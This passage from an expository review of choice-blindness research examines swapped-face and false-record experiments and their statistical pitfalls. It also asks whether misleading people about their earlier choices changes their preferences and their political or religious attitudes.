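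The photograph experiment is also less about liking than it first appears, because participants were guessing which picture had scored higher in a competition. Someone who saw the wrong picture could think they had guessed differently without this conflicting with their own taste. The photographs were also easier to remember than faces. These results are good evidence that choice blindness can almost disappear, but weaker evidence about the faces in the original experiment.

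The pupil data leave it unclear whether people notice swaps they don't report. In the photograph experiment, only 16 usable trials, from 11 people, had swaps that went unreported both during the experiment and afterwards, and pupils did not widen significantly on these trials. With faces, pupils widened significantly on swaps people never reported, about as much as on those they reported at once. But mental effort also widens pupils, so a wider pupil doesn't prove that someone knows about a swap. Participants also saw the picture they had rejected on manipulated trials and the one they had chosen on ordinary trials. They may have looked at the rejected picture less while deciding, which could affect how they responded when they saw it again.

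An earlier eye-tracking experiment by the Lund group (Pärnamets and colleagues, 2023) led to the opposite conclusion. Vogel, a member of the group, reports that pupil size differed very little between undetected swaps and ordinary trials, but that pupils widened significantly when people detected a swap. He takes this as clear evidence against covert detection. Grassi and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing wider pupils on unreported swaps too, though less so than on reported ones. Both descriptions could be true if there was a small but real difference. The Lund researchers attributed the increase on unreported swaps to mental effort, while Grassi and colleagues think some participants had noticed the swap without reporting it. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right because it had no memory test at the end.

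In another experiment, Vogel scanned the brains of 57 people during a similar task with faces. When people detected a swap, areas linked to monitoring rewards and sensory predictions became more active. He found no increase when they failed to report one. If most of these people had silently noticed the swap, their brains would probably have shown at least some of the same response, although a study of this size can easily miss a weak one.

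The supermarket results are also hard to explain just by shoppers noticing the swaps and saying nothing. Hall and colleagues revealed the trick and then gave shoppers another chance to say they had noticed. Shoppers could easily have claimed this to avoid looking foolish, but they reported only 6% to 7% of the swaps at this stage. Many participants in the Lund experiments also seemed astonished when they learned about the trick. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, everyone claimed to have noticed. Grassi and colleagues reasonably argue that there is no good reason for covert detection to occur only on computers, but it seems to have been much less common at the jam stand.

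Asking people to report swaps tests more directly whether they notice swaps but stay silent. Vogel recruited 200 people for an online experiment with faces and warned half of them that some results would be false. People who got no warning missed 58% of the swaps, while those told to look for them missed 24%. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports the same basic result. Politeness can't easily explain the 24%, since reporting swaps was the task, although some online participants may not have been paying attention. The warning could have reduced misses by making people more willing to speak up, more watchful, or both. The 24% is close to a rough estimate that people completely missed a fifth of the swapped faces in Grassi and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments differ enough that this may be a coincidence.

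### Trusting the experimenter

When people suspect a mismatch, whether they report it may depend on how much they trust the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments. In the first, 77 students chose between faces in 15 pairs, with swaps on trials 7, 10 and 14. They explained each choice by pressing one of several buttons, one of which was labelled "I chose the other card".

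For two of the three groups, the computer appeared to crash after trial 8. An actor playing a researcher came to help. He fixed the problem confidently for one group and told the other that he didn't really have the skills for it.

| Swaps detected | Trial 7, before the crash | Trial 10 | Trial 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
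| No crash | 13% | 13% | 29% |

Seeing an incompetent researcher made people about four times as likely to report the next swap as seeing a competent one. By trial 14, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

In the next experiment, which had no crash, the actor pretended to be another participant and chatted with 41 students in the waiting room, either praising the laboratory or criticizing it. Five of the 20 students who had heard criticism reported the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who had heard praise. In the third experiment, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the researchers sound either more or less experienced. Doubts about the researchers again increased detection of the first swap but not of later ones.

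The last two experiments also produced more false alarms among people with doubts. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, can separate how well people distinguish swaps from ordinary trials from how ready they are to report one. It measures the ability to distinguish them as

*d*′ = *z*(share of swaps reported) − *z*(share of ordinary trials reported as swaps),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the waiting-room experiment, students who had heard praise reported 7.9% of swaps and 0.4% of ordinary trials, so *d*′ is about 1.2. For those who had heard criticism, the figures were 20% and 2.9%, and *d*′ is about 1.1. They were no better at telling swaps from ordinary trials, but they were readier to say that something was wrong. This is only a rough estimate, since 0.4% represents a single false alarm.

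Marchant and colleagues similarly suggest that a swap produces a noisy error signal, which people report only if it is strong enough. People normally assume that researchers don't make mistakes, so they need a strong signal before they blame the experiment. Vogel's online results fit this explanation. The later the first swap came, the less likely people were to detect it, perhaps because they had come to trust the computer after seeing so many correct faces.

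These experiments don't show how many people keep quiet about swaps they are sure of. Doubting the researcher could make people more willing to report what they already know, but it could also make them take a vague suspicion more seriously. Even with an incompetent researcher, people reported fewer than half of the swaps.

### What "blindness" can mean

A participant who doesn't report a swap may have failed to notice it, as the word "blindness" suggests. This probably happens with some swaps of unfamiliar faces, because people miss some even when they are looking for them. Other participants may notice the swap and play along, or notice a mismatch and blame their own memory. Some may also decide that the new picture is just as good and change their minds. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, several people said the pictures were so similar that they had more or less guessed.

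People can retain some trace of their real choice and still accept the wrong one. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider used a brain–computer interface to study choice blindness, and found that people continued to monitor internal information about their decision even when they accepted a false outcome. This information influenced them less than the misleading evidence in front of them. The right questions may help people recover their real choice. Marchant and colleagues cite an experiment in which detection was 80% when interviewers helped people describe how they had made their choice, compared with 33% without this help.

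Trusting a photograph over a faint memory is often sensible, because photographs don't normally change. People who do this are wrong about which face they picked, but they may still know what they find attractive, so missing a swap is weak evidence that someone had no preference. Grassi and colleagues point to studies in which people had more reason to know their own answers. Children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of swaps, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, detected almost all of them.

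Whether people missed a swap or noticed it and kept quiet also affects how to explain any later increase in their liking for the option they were wrongly told they chose. People who missed the swap may like the option more because they believe they chose it. That can't explain a change in those who noticed and played along, so theirs must have another cause, such as having just listed reasons in the option's favour.

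## Do people come to like what they were wrongly told they chose?

Suppose a man is handed the photograph he didn't choose, accepts it as his choice, explains why he likes it, and picks that face when he sees the pair again. The trick may have changed his taste, but he might also have switched without it, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next for no particular reason. Researchers overlooked this problem for half a century in the best-known experiments on how choosing affects liking.

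### Brehm's experiment

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household objects, then let them choose between two that they had rated about equally. When they rated the objects again, they gave the chosen one a higher rating than before and the rejected one a lower rating. Psychologists call this change the spreading of alternatives and the method the free-choice paradigm. Later experimenters found spreading in many groups, including young children and capuchin monkeys. Most of them explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something attractive.

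Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear when nobody's liking has changed. They assumed only that ratings and choices both partly reflect what people like, and that ratings contain some error.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose 400 people rate two paintings. Half of them really like painting A at 6 and painting B at 4, and the other half like A at 4 and B at 6. Every rating is wrong by one point, with errors up and down equally likely. A quarter of the people will then rate both paintings 5, because their errors happen to hide the difference. The experimenter asks these 100 people to choose, and they all pick the painting they really prefer. When they rate the paintings again, they make new errors, which average out to zero:

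| | Average first rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen painting | 5 | 6 |
| Rejected painting | 5 | 4 |

The ratings have spread by two points, but everyone likes the paintings exactly as much as before. More generally, if *q* is the chance that people choose the painting they really prefer, then in this example

false spread = (true difference in liking) × (2*q* − 1).

The false spread is two points when *q* is 1, one point when *q* is 0.75, and zero when *q* is 0.5, so a choice unrelated to people's tastes can't create it.

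Brehm's comparison group, who rated the objects twice without choosing, did not solve the problem. As Johansson and colleagues explained in their 2011 chapter, Brehm left out the 21% of choosers who had picked the object they rated lower. These choosers' second ratings would probably have moved in the opposite direction, while similar people remained in the comparison group.

A 2007 study of four-year-olds has a related flaw. Each child chose one sticker (A) over another (B) that they seemed to like equally, then chose between B and a third sticker (C). Only 37% picked B, and the researchers took anything below 50% as a sign that rejecting B had made children like it less. But a child who picks A over B must rank the stickers, from best to worst, ABC, ACB or CAB, and C beats B in two of those orders. If all orders are equally common to begin with, about a third of children should pick B even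 if their tastes never change.

### Choosing after the second ranking

Chen and Risen tested their argument by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students made this choice between the two rankings, as in Brehm's experiment. The other half made it after both rankings, when it was too late to affect either. A second experiment with 100 students made the choice more serious, because they expected to take the chosen print home. The average spread, in places on the list, was:

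| | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Thus, even among people who had not yet chosen, the ratings of the print they would later choose and the one they would reject had moved apart. The difference between the groups was not significant in the first experiment and fell just short of significance in the second. When Chen and Risen analysed the first experiment as Brehm had, leaving out the choosers who had picked the ninth print, they got a significant effect that the full comparison did not support.

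The results do not rule out a real effect of choosing. In the second experiment, the difference between the groups corresponds to a *d* of about 0.38. To measure such an effect properly, researchers have to separate the choice from the tastes that normally guide it, and the card trick is one way to do this.

### Picking the same face again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people 15 pairs of women's faces, each pair for four seconds, and asked them to choose one face from each. People explained their choice for six of the pairs, but in three of these the experimenter had swapped the faces, so they were holding the one they had rejected. After each explanation, they rated the face in their hand from 1 to 10, and then the other face. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, without any swaps, and finally rated every face individually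 in random order.

Because the experimenter swapped half of the six pairs at random, people were as likely to end up holding the face they had rejected as the one they had chosen. A coin toss had in effect decided which face they would think they had picked. Noisy preferences therefore can't explain why the two kinds of trial came out so differently:

| | Ordinary pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
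| Picked the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| First rating of the face originally chosen | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| First rating of the face originally rejected | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Final rating of the face originally chosen | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Final rating of the face originally rejected | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The difference in choices is too large to be an artifact of the analysis. Johansson and colleagues treated the 120 swapped trials as independent, although each person contributed three. The result would still be significant even if each person had given the same answer all three times.

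By the end, most of the change was in ratings of the rejected face, which were 0.6 points higher after a swap. Ratings of the chosen face were only 0.2 points lower, not a significant difference. The final gap between the two faces was about one point smaller for swapped pairs than for ordinary ones (*d* = 0.73).

People detected a third of the swaps, counting those they mentioned only afterwards. They later picked their original choice again in 82.5% of the detected pairs, but in only 43.8% of the undetected ones. The second figure is below half, but at 35 of 80 trials it is compatible with people choosing at random. In the final ratings of the undetected pairs, the face people had originally chosen was still ahead by 0.09 points. On average, an undetected swap seems to have removed the original preference without creating an opposite one.

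The figure of 43.8% probably also exaggerates the effect. People miss more swaps when their preference is weak, and they would have changed their minds about some of those pairs anyway. Separating the trials by detection therefore brings back the kind of selection that Chen and Risen warned about. Comparing all swapped pairs with all ordinary ones is fairer, and Johansson and colleagues did this in their main analysis.

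The researchers also considered whether people had noticed the swaps, kept quiet and changed their later answers to please the experimenter. They thought this very unlikely, partly because the effect was much smaller when people reported a swap. But if someone noticed a swap but kept quiet, that trial would be counted as undetected.

### Did people just look at the face for longer?

People who explain a swapped choice also spend more time looking at the face they rejected, which could make them like it more. Johansson and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. Twenty people did the card trick without any ratings and looked at the face for about nine seconds while explaining their choice. Another 20 held one face from each of the six pairs for ten seconds and gave no explanation. In three pairs this was the face they had chosen, and in the other three it was openly the one they had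 rejected. Everyone then chose again, and this is how often they picked the same face as before:

| Face they had held | Card trick | Looking only |
|---|---|---|
| The one they chose | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| The one they rejected | 61.6% | 78.3% |

Johansson and colleagues compared the two figures in the bottom row, found a significant difference, and concluded that mere exposure could not be the mechanism. Each figure comes from 60 trials, with 37 consistent choices after a swap and 47 after looking. The difference was in the direction they expected, but one more consistent choice after a swap would have made it non-significant.

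The analysis again treated trials from the same person as independent. The test statistic was 3.97 and had to exceed 3.84. If a person's three answers have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the statistic should be roughly

3.97 / (1 + 2*ρ*).

A correlation of only 0.02 would bring this below 3.84. Some people are probably more consistent than others, so a correlation of that size would not be surprising.

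The people who only looked were also slightly more consistent than the card-trick group when they held the face they had chosen, so it makes more sense to compare how much consistency fell in each group when people held the rejected face. It fell by 21.7 percentage points with the card trick and by 10 points with looking only. The 11.7-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points even if all the trials are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The 10-point fall was not significant either, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real fall. If the fall is real, a longer look explains nearly half of the effect in this experiment.

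One long look also differs from the repeated encounters that normally produce the mere exposure effect. It was a suitable control here because the card trick also involved a single look, but we can learn little from it about the effects of repeated exposure. Other evidence makes exposure an unlikely explanation for the large effect in the first experiment. Chow and colleagues showed people faces up to seven times and found no increase in liking, so a few extra seconds with one face should have little effect on liking.

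A harder problem is that people in the card-trick group argued for the rejected face, while the others only looked at it. Listing a face's good points might make someone like it more, whatever they believe about their earlier choice. Johansson and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the explanation. That would have required a third group, who explained what was attractive about a face they knew they had rejected.

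### Two weeks later

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, noticed another problem with Johansson and colleagues' first experiment. In the first round of ratings, people always rated the supposedly chosen face first. They might have given the first face a higher number out of habit and remembered that number when they rated the faces again. This can't explain the second experiment, in which nobody rated anything and consistency still fell from 83.3% to 61.6% after a swap.

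Taya and colleagues avoided the problem by moving all the ratings to a separate task. In Singapore, 32 people chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer. They only chose in ten pairs, explained their real choice in five, and explained a swapped face in the other five. About six minutes later, they rated the faces one at a time in random order. Of the 32, 25 rated them again online about two weeks later. For these 25 people, the face they had really chosen was ahead by the following amounts, in standard deviations of their ratings:

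| | After six minutes | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After six minutes, a swap had reduced people's preference for the face they chose by nearly half, compared with pairs where they only chose. Explaining a real choice had strengthened the preference by a similar amount. Even after a swap, people still preferred the face they had really chosen, on average. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of the others, a difference that was not significant. How long they looked at the face while explaining was unrelated to how much their ratings changed, which is more evidence against exposure as the cause.

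After two weeks, the results for the three kinds of pair were almost identical, though with 25 people a small remaining effect could have gone undetected. However, the gap for swapped pairs had grown significantly since the first session, so people had moved back towards their original preference.

### Choosing between things they could not see

A swap contradicts a choice someone has already made. Researchers can also make people believe they chose something when they had no information to choose with. A blind choice like this can't reflect people's tastes, so it shouldn't produce the false spread in Chen and Risen's argument. Izuma and Murayama (2013) confirmed this with simulations in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. They also describe the first blind-choice experiments, with children and monkeys, as an elegant answer to the criticism but hard to interpret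 for other reasons.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, tried this with 21 adults. They asked them to rate, from 1 to 6, how happy they would be to spend a holiday in each of 80 places. They then told participants that pairs of place names would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one on the left or the right. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings of symbols. After each choice, two place names appeared, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly picked. In most pairs, the participant had given both places the same rating.

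When people rated the places again, their ratings of the ones they had been told they chose rose by about a tenth of a point at most, and their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference between chosen and rejected places fell just short of significance. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and the ratings did not change. People therefore seem to need to believe that they picked a place themselves to like it more, and seeing a star next to its name is not enough.

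Johansson and colleagues cite Holden's objection that picking between unseen options is too unlike a real decision to count as a choice. The objection matters less for told preferences, where people may believe they chose something they never weighed up. Sharot and colleagues had in effect given people a record of a choice that nobody had made. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, also cite blind choices as evidence that spreading can occur without the flaw in Brehm's method.

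### Choices with money at stake

Economists have looked for the same effect in choices involving real money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, criticised earlier studies for relying on ratings, hypothetical choices and deception. In their large preregistered experiment, people first chose between a target lottery and another that was randomly assigned to be obviously better or obviously worse. This let the researchers control, without deceiving anyone, whether people chose the target. People then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

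People who had picked the target the first time picked it the second time almost exactly as often as those who had rejected it. If choosing something makes people like it more, the first group should have picked it more often. Alós-Ferrer and Granic conclude that any such effect is probably too small to matter for choices like these.

This is good evidence that merely choosing something does not always make people like it more, but it is a weaker test of whether telling people their preferences changes them. People who take the better of two lotteries know why they took it, and their choice doesn't show them whether they would prefer it to a third. Nobody misled them about their tastes. People can also see every prize and probability in a lottery, while two similar faces leave more room to find new reasons for a preference. Johansson and colleagues measured a second choice as well as ratings,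 although that choice had no consequences for participants.

### Can the change last for years?

In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) reported that people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had chosen about three years earlier. Johansson and colleagues describe this as a follow-up to the blind choices, but these participants had seen both names and chosen openly, so the study did not test false beliefs about what they chose.

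Of the 39 people in the original experiment, 18 took part again. Nine had made their own choices, and a computer had chosen for the other nine. The first group's ratings had risen for destinations they had chosen from equally rated pairs. To check for Chen and Risen's problem, Sharot and colleagues asked the second group to make their own choices at the end. Years earlier, this group's second ratings had already moved towards the places they would eventually choose, as Chen and Risen would predict. The first group's ratings had risen more, but Sharot and colleagues' direct comparison uses ratings made minutes after the choices, so the evidence for a lasting effect beyond noise is thin.

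In another long-term study, Coppin and colleagues let people decide whether to spend money on the next smell before they knew what it would be. People found the smells they had paid for more pleasant, immediately and a week later. Johansson and colleagues think this is better explained by people justifying what they had spent than by a choice between two options.

Experience may also weaken these effects. None of the holidaymakers in Sharot and colleagues' study had to visit the places they chose. In 1971, Vroom and Deci followed business graduates after they had chosen jobs, and found that their inflated opinion of the chosen job declined once they were doing it. Their lower opinion of the jobs they had turned down persisted, perhaps because they never tried those jobs.

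### How large is the change?

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that avoided the problem with Brehm's method, with 2,191 people in total. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.40, with a plausible range from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that journals had inflated it by leaving out studies that failed to find the effect. An earlier average, from four studies in Izuma and Murayama's review, was 0.26.

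Johansson and colleagues compare their 0.73 with that lower average and argue that a swapped choice has a stronger effect than a blind one. This is plausible, because people in the card trick had seen both faces, thought they had picked one, and had given reasons for picking it. But the comparison is rough, because the 0.73 was calculated across trials and each person contributed several. The average is also only an indirect guide to the effect of false information, because the 43 pooled studies tested whether choosing changes preferences.

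A false belief about an earlier choice can probably remove half to nearly all of a mild preference between two strangers' faces for several minutes. The one study that checked two weeks later found no remaining effect. No study has shown that being misled once about a choice gives people a lasting preference for something they had rejected.

Even the short-term change may partly be in what people said they liked rather than in what they actually liked. When people rated the faces again, they might have remembered which ones they had supposedly chosen and tried to be consistent. That would also explain why the effect was gone after two weeks, when they had probably forgotten. Sharot and colleagues cite experiments in which choosing changed people's ratings even when they couldn't remember the choice, including a 2001 study of people with amnesia. But that study used the free-choice paradigm,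 so its results could have come from noisy ratings.

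## Can a false record change moral and political opinions?

Most people have no settled view about which of two strangers' faces is more attractive, and nothing depends on their answer. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this objection to the card trick in 2006 and suggested moral questions as a harder test. According to Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), the Lund group responded by looking for a way to change the answers on a survey form after someone had filled it in. They tried tiny magnets and vanishing ink, then settled on an old magician's trick with a slip of paper.

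### Reversing the question

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their privacy. The others rated current issues, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

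The two-page form was attached to a clipboard. On the first page, some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered versions with the opposite meaning. When people folded this page behind the clipboard to reach the next one, the slip stuck to the back and came off. Their ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researcher then asked them to read out three statements, two of which had been reversed, and explain their ratings.

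| | Principles | Current issues |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected at once | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Said afterwards that something had seemed wrong | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Total | 44.4% | 50.0% |

Overall, 69% of people accepted at least one of the two reversals. Those who corrected an answer usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The reversals people missed moved their positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they were not confined to weak opinions.

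Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing people's original answers. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The raters' estimates of people's positions also correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers, so people whose reversed ratings showed a strong view tended to argue for it strongly.

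People can argue well for a view without holding it, as debaters do. Hall and colleagues explained the trick at the end of the session and did not ask participants for their ratings again, so this experiment can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

### Voting intentions in Sweden

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers and then asked about their opinions again. In the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election, 160 people in Malmö and Lund marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line that ran from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing one. They then rated 12 issues on which the coalitions disagreed, such as petrol tax and unemployment benefit.

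For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the originals. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person. The other 47 kept their own answers. Everyone explained some of their answers, and the experimenter then tallied the answers with them to see which coalition came out ahead. Finally, the participants marked their voting intention again.

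People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted a total that placed them on the wrong side. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards this total, compared with 1.7 mm in the group with unaltered answers (*d* ≈ 0.66).

Hall and colleagues say that 48% of the people with altered answers were willing to consider changing coalition, while polls at the time put undecided voters at about 10%. The 48% is made up of four groups:

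| Before | After | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| One coalition | The other coalition | 10% |
| One coalition | Undecided | 19% |
| Undecided | One coalition | 6% |
| Undecided | Undecided | 12% |

The last two groups were undecided beforehand, so the trick led at most 29% of people to abandon a coalition they had supported. That is still a lot for a short conversation in which nobody argued with them. But the researchers revealed the trick immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these people would have voted differently.

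### Argentina and the United States

An independent team repeated the experiment before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, had magicians posing as researchers question 56 people in Buenos Aires. The participants noticed only 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, but nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other one. That would have been very unlikely if the true rate of switching had been 10%, as in Sweden.

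The team also ran an online version, which 3,106 people completed. For 2,472 of them, the computer moved two answers to the other side of the scale, and they missed 55% of these changes. The team then told them that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Voting intentions changed for 5% of this group and 3.9% of the comparison group, a difference that was not significant.

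The Swedish and Argentine results are not directly comparable, because Swedes marked a point on a line, which can register a small change, while Argentines named a candidate. Argentina's election was also a polarised contest between two men. When the researchers in Buenos Aires asked people why they hadn't switched, some mentioned strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about.

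Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, tested a milder change during the 2016 presidential campaign. They asked 136 people, at the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump or on the streets of New York, to compare the candidates on 12 traits, such as trustworthiness. They then moved most of each person's extreme ratings to the middle of the scale and asked why so many of the answers were "open-minded". A week before the election, they repeated this online with 498 people. Strandberg gives the results:

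| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Altered ratings that people corrected | 12% | 41% |
| People who explained why they were open-minded | 94% | 72% |
| Later overall view of the candidates | No different from the control group | No different from the control group |

Clinton's and Trump's supporters were equally likely to accept the changes. One Trump supporter explained, "I guess I fall somewhere in the middle." But most people like to think of themselves as open-minded, so the supporters may have welcomed the description without reconsidering either candidate.

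*Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people corrected more ratings online than on paper because they know computers can malfunction but do not expect ink to move. This may be part of the reason, but the online and paper versions also differed in how many ratings were changed and in whether people explained themselves aloud or in writing. In Argentina, people noticed about as many changes on paper as online.

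These studies confirm that people often accept false records of their political answers, but not that this changes how people vote. The main evidence for an effect on voting is still the Swedish experiment.

### A week later

The best evidence that a false record can change an opinion comes from Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They ran two experiments at Lund University, with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all pupils, and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Everyone read the proposals aloud and confirmed their positions, and half also explained their positions. Participants could change any answer by pressing a button.

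A few minutes later, participants rated the same proposals on paper, mixed with new ones. They did so again about a week later, and only then did the researchers reveal the trick. People had corrected about half of the altered answers. This is how often their later ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer:

| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
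|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

As with the face experiments, looking only at the changes people accepted exaggerates the effect, so it is fairer to compare all altered answers with all unaltered ones. Averaging the first two rows, weighted by how often people accepted the changes, puts 26% of altered answers on the other side a week later in the first experiment, compared with 12% of unaltered answers. In the second experiment, the figures are 27% and 17%. By this measure, the false record left 10 to 14 more opinions in every 100 on the other side a week later.

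After a few minutes, altered answers had moved on average about 12 or 13 mm further towards the other side than unaltered ones, on a 100 mm scale. A week later, the difference was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second. Strandberg and colleagues compare their results with a 2016 experiment in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted attitudes towards transgender people by about 10 points out of 100. Their comparison uses only the altered answers that people accepted, which had moved by 10 to 20 mm after a week. Across all altered answers, the effect was smaller than that of the conversation.

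Strandberg and colleagues still found some effect after a week, whereas Taya and colleagues found none for faces after two. Political positions may be easier to remember because people can put them into words. But Taya and colleagues' follow-up was small and came after twice as long a delay, so the results may not conflict. Strandberg and colleagues did not follow anyone for more than a week, and the effect was already shrinking by then.

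### Does explaining a false answer strengthen it?

Strandberg and colleagues concluded that opinions change more when people explain the false answer. Their combined estimates for the two experiments imply these average movements towards the false answer, in millimetres:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and only confirmed | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |
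| Corrected, after only confirming | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, after explaining | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Among accepted answers, explaining seems to have added about 10 mm to the shift, and the addition lasted a week. But people who explained their answers accepted about 45% of the altered ones, compared with about 55% for people who only confirmed them. If explaining an answer helped some people notice that it was wrong, the remaining answers would mostly be ones people found easy to accept, and those might have shifted further even without an explanation.

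A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose explaining led people to correct 10 in every 100 altered answers that they would otherwise have accepted, and that none of those answers would have moved. Leaving them out would raise the average movement of the rest to

19.6 × 55/45 ≈ 24 mm.

The actual figure was 30.3 mm, so selection probably accounts for less than half of the difference. The remaining 6 mm is uncertain by about the same amount.

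Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 mm, which was not significant in either experiment. Asking people to explain an answer may therefore have opposite effects. It gives them a better chance of noticing a mistake, but if they don't notice it, they may persuade themselves further of the false position.

How long people talked did not affect how far their views moved on the answers they accepted. But when people eventually corrected an answer, those who had spent longer on it moved slightly more towards the false position. Based on informal observation, the researchers think these people often began to defend the false answer before realising it was wrong.

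People may also persuade themselves with their own arguments when nobody has misled them. In a grant report published by the Portuguese research foundation Fundação Bial, Olson and colleagues compared a choice-blindness procedure with a version without deception. They found no large differences between the two, and proposed that holding a false belief and explaining one's answer may each change attitudes separately. If so, some of the change in the Lund experiments may not have depended on a false belief.

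### Who corrects a false answer?

Whether people correct an altered answer depends more on how sure they were about that particular question than on how interested they are in politics. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, average confidence had been 77 out of 100 for the answers people later corrected and 58 for those they accepted. General political involvement made no difference. In the 2013 study, Swedish voters who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views were also no more likely to correct altered answers.

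People may be more likely to notice a reversed answer when they are involved in the specific issue. In the 2012 study, politically active people noticed more reversed answers about current issues than about general principles. Strong opinions helped only partly, since people missed 31% of the reversals even when they had originally marked the very end of the scale.

It is less clear whether larger changes are easier to notice. People in the 2012 study noticed more reversals of extreme answers, but reversing an extreme answer also moved it further, for example from 9 to 1. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether people noticed these reversals because the opinions were strong or because the changes were large. In the 2013 study, the answers people corrected had not moved significantly further than the ones they accepted.

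Reasoning style may also affect whether people correct a false record. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people who did better on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers corrected more of the altered answers. Left-leaning people also corrected more, but the researchers think this was probably because the sample contained more people who were strongly left-wing than strongly right-wing.

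Religious beliefs are a demanding test because they are often central to how people see themselves. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, altered people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, many participants accepted and justified the reversed answers. Religious people noticed the changes about as often as atheists did. The manipulation also had a large effect on religious attitudes measured later (*d* > 1). This suggests that a false record can influence what people report even about beliefs that matter to them, though the effect may not last.

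### Is a moved mark a changed opinion?

People may go along with a false answer because they don't want to contradict the researcher or a form that appears to be in their own handwriting. Marchant and colleagues found that people report more swaps when the researcher seems incompetent, which suggests that deference matters. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* gives evidence that some people notice a swap and keep quiet.

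Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy for participants in the 2012 study to object. They said that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge participants' opinions. People sometimes tick the wrong box by mistake, so participants could correct an answer without accusing anyone. At the end, as in the jam study, the researchers let people say whether something had seemed wrong.

The follow-up ratings are better evidence against this objection. People who had agreed with a false answer only to avoid an awkward moment could have returned to their real opinion on a paper form a few minutes later, or a week later, when half the proposals on the form were new and nobody was asking them to defend anything. Many did, but enough stayed on the other side that politeness during the first conversation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some may still have tried to be consistent with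 what they remembered saying, since they knew the same researchers would see the form.

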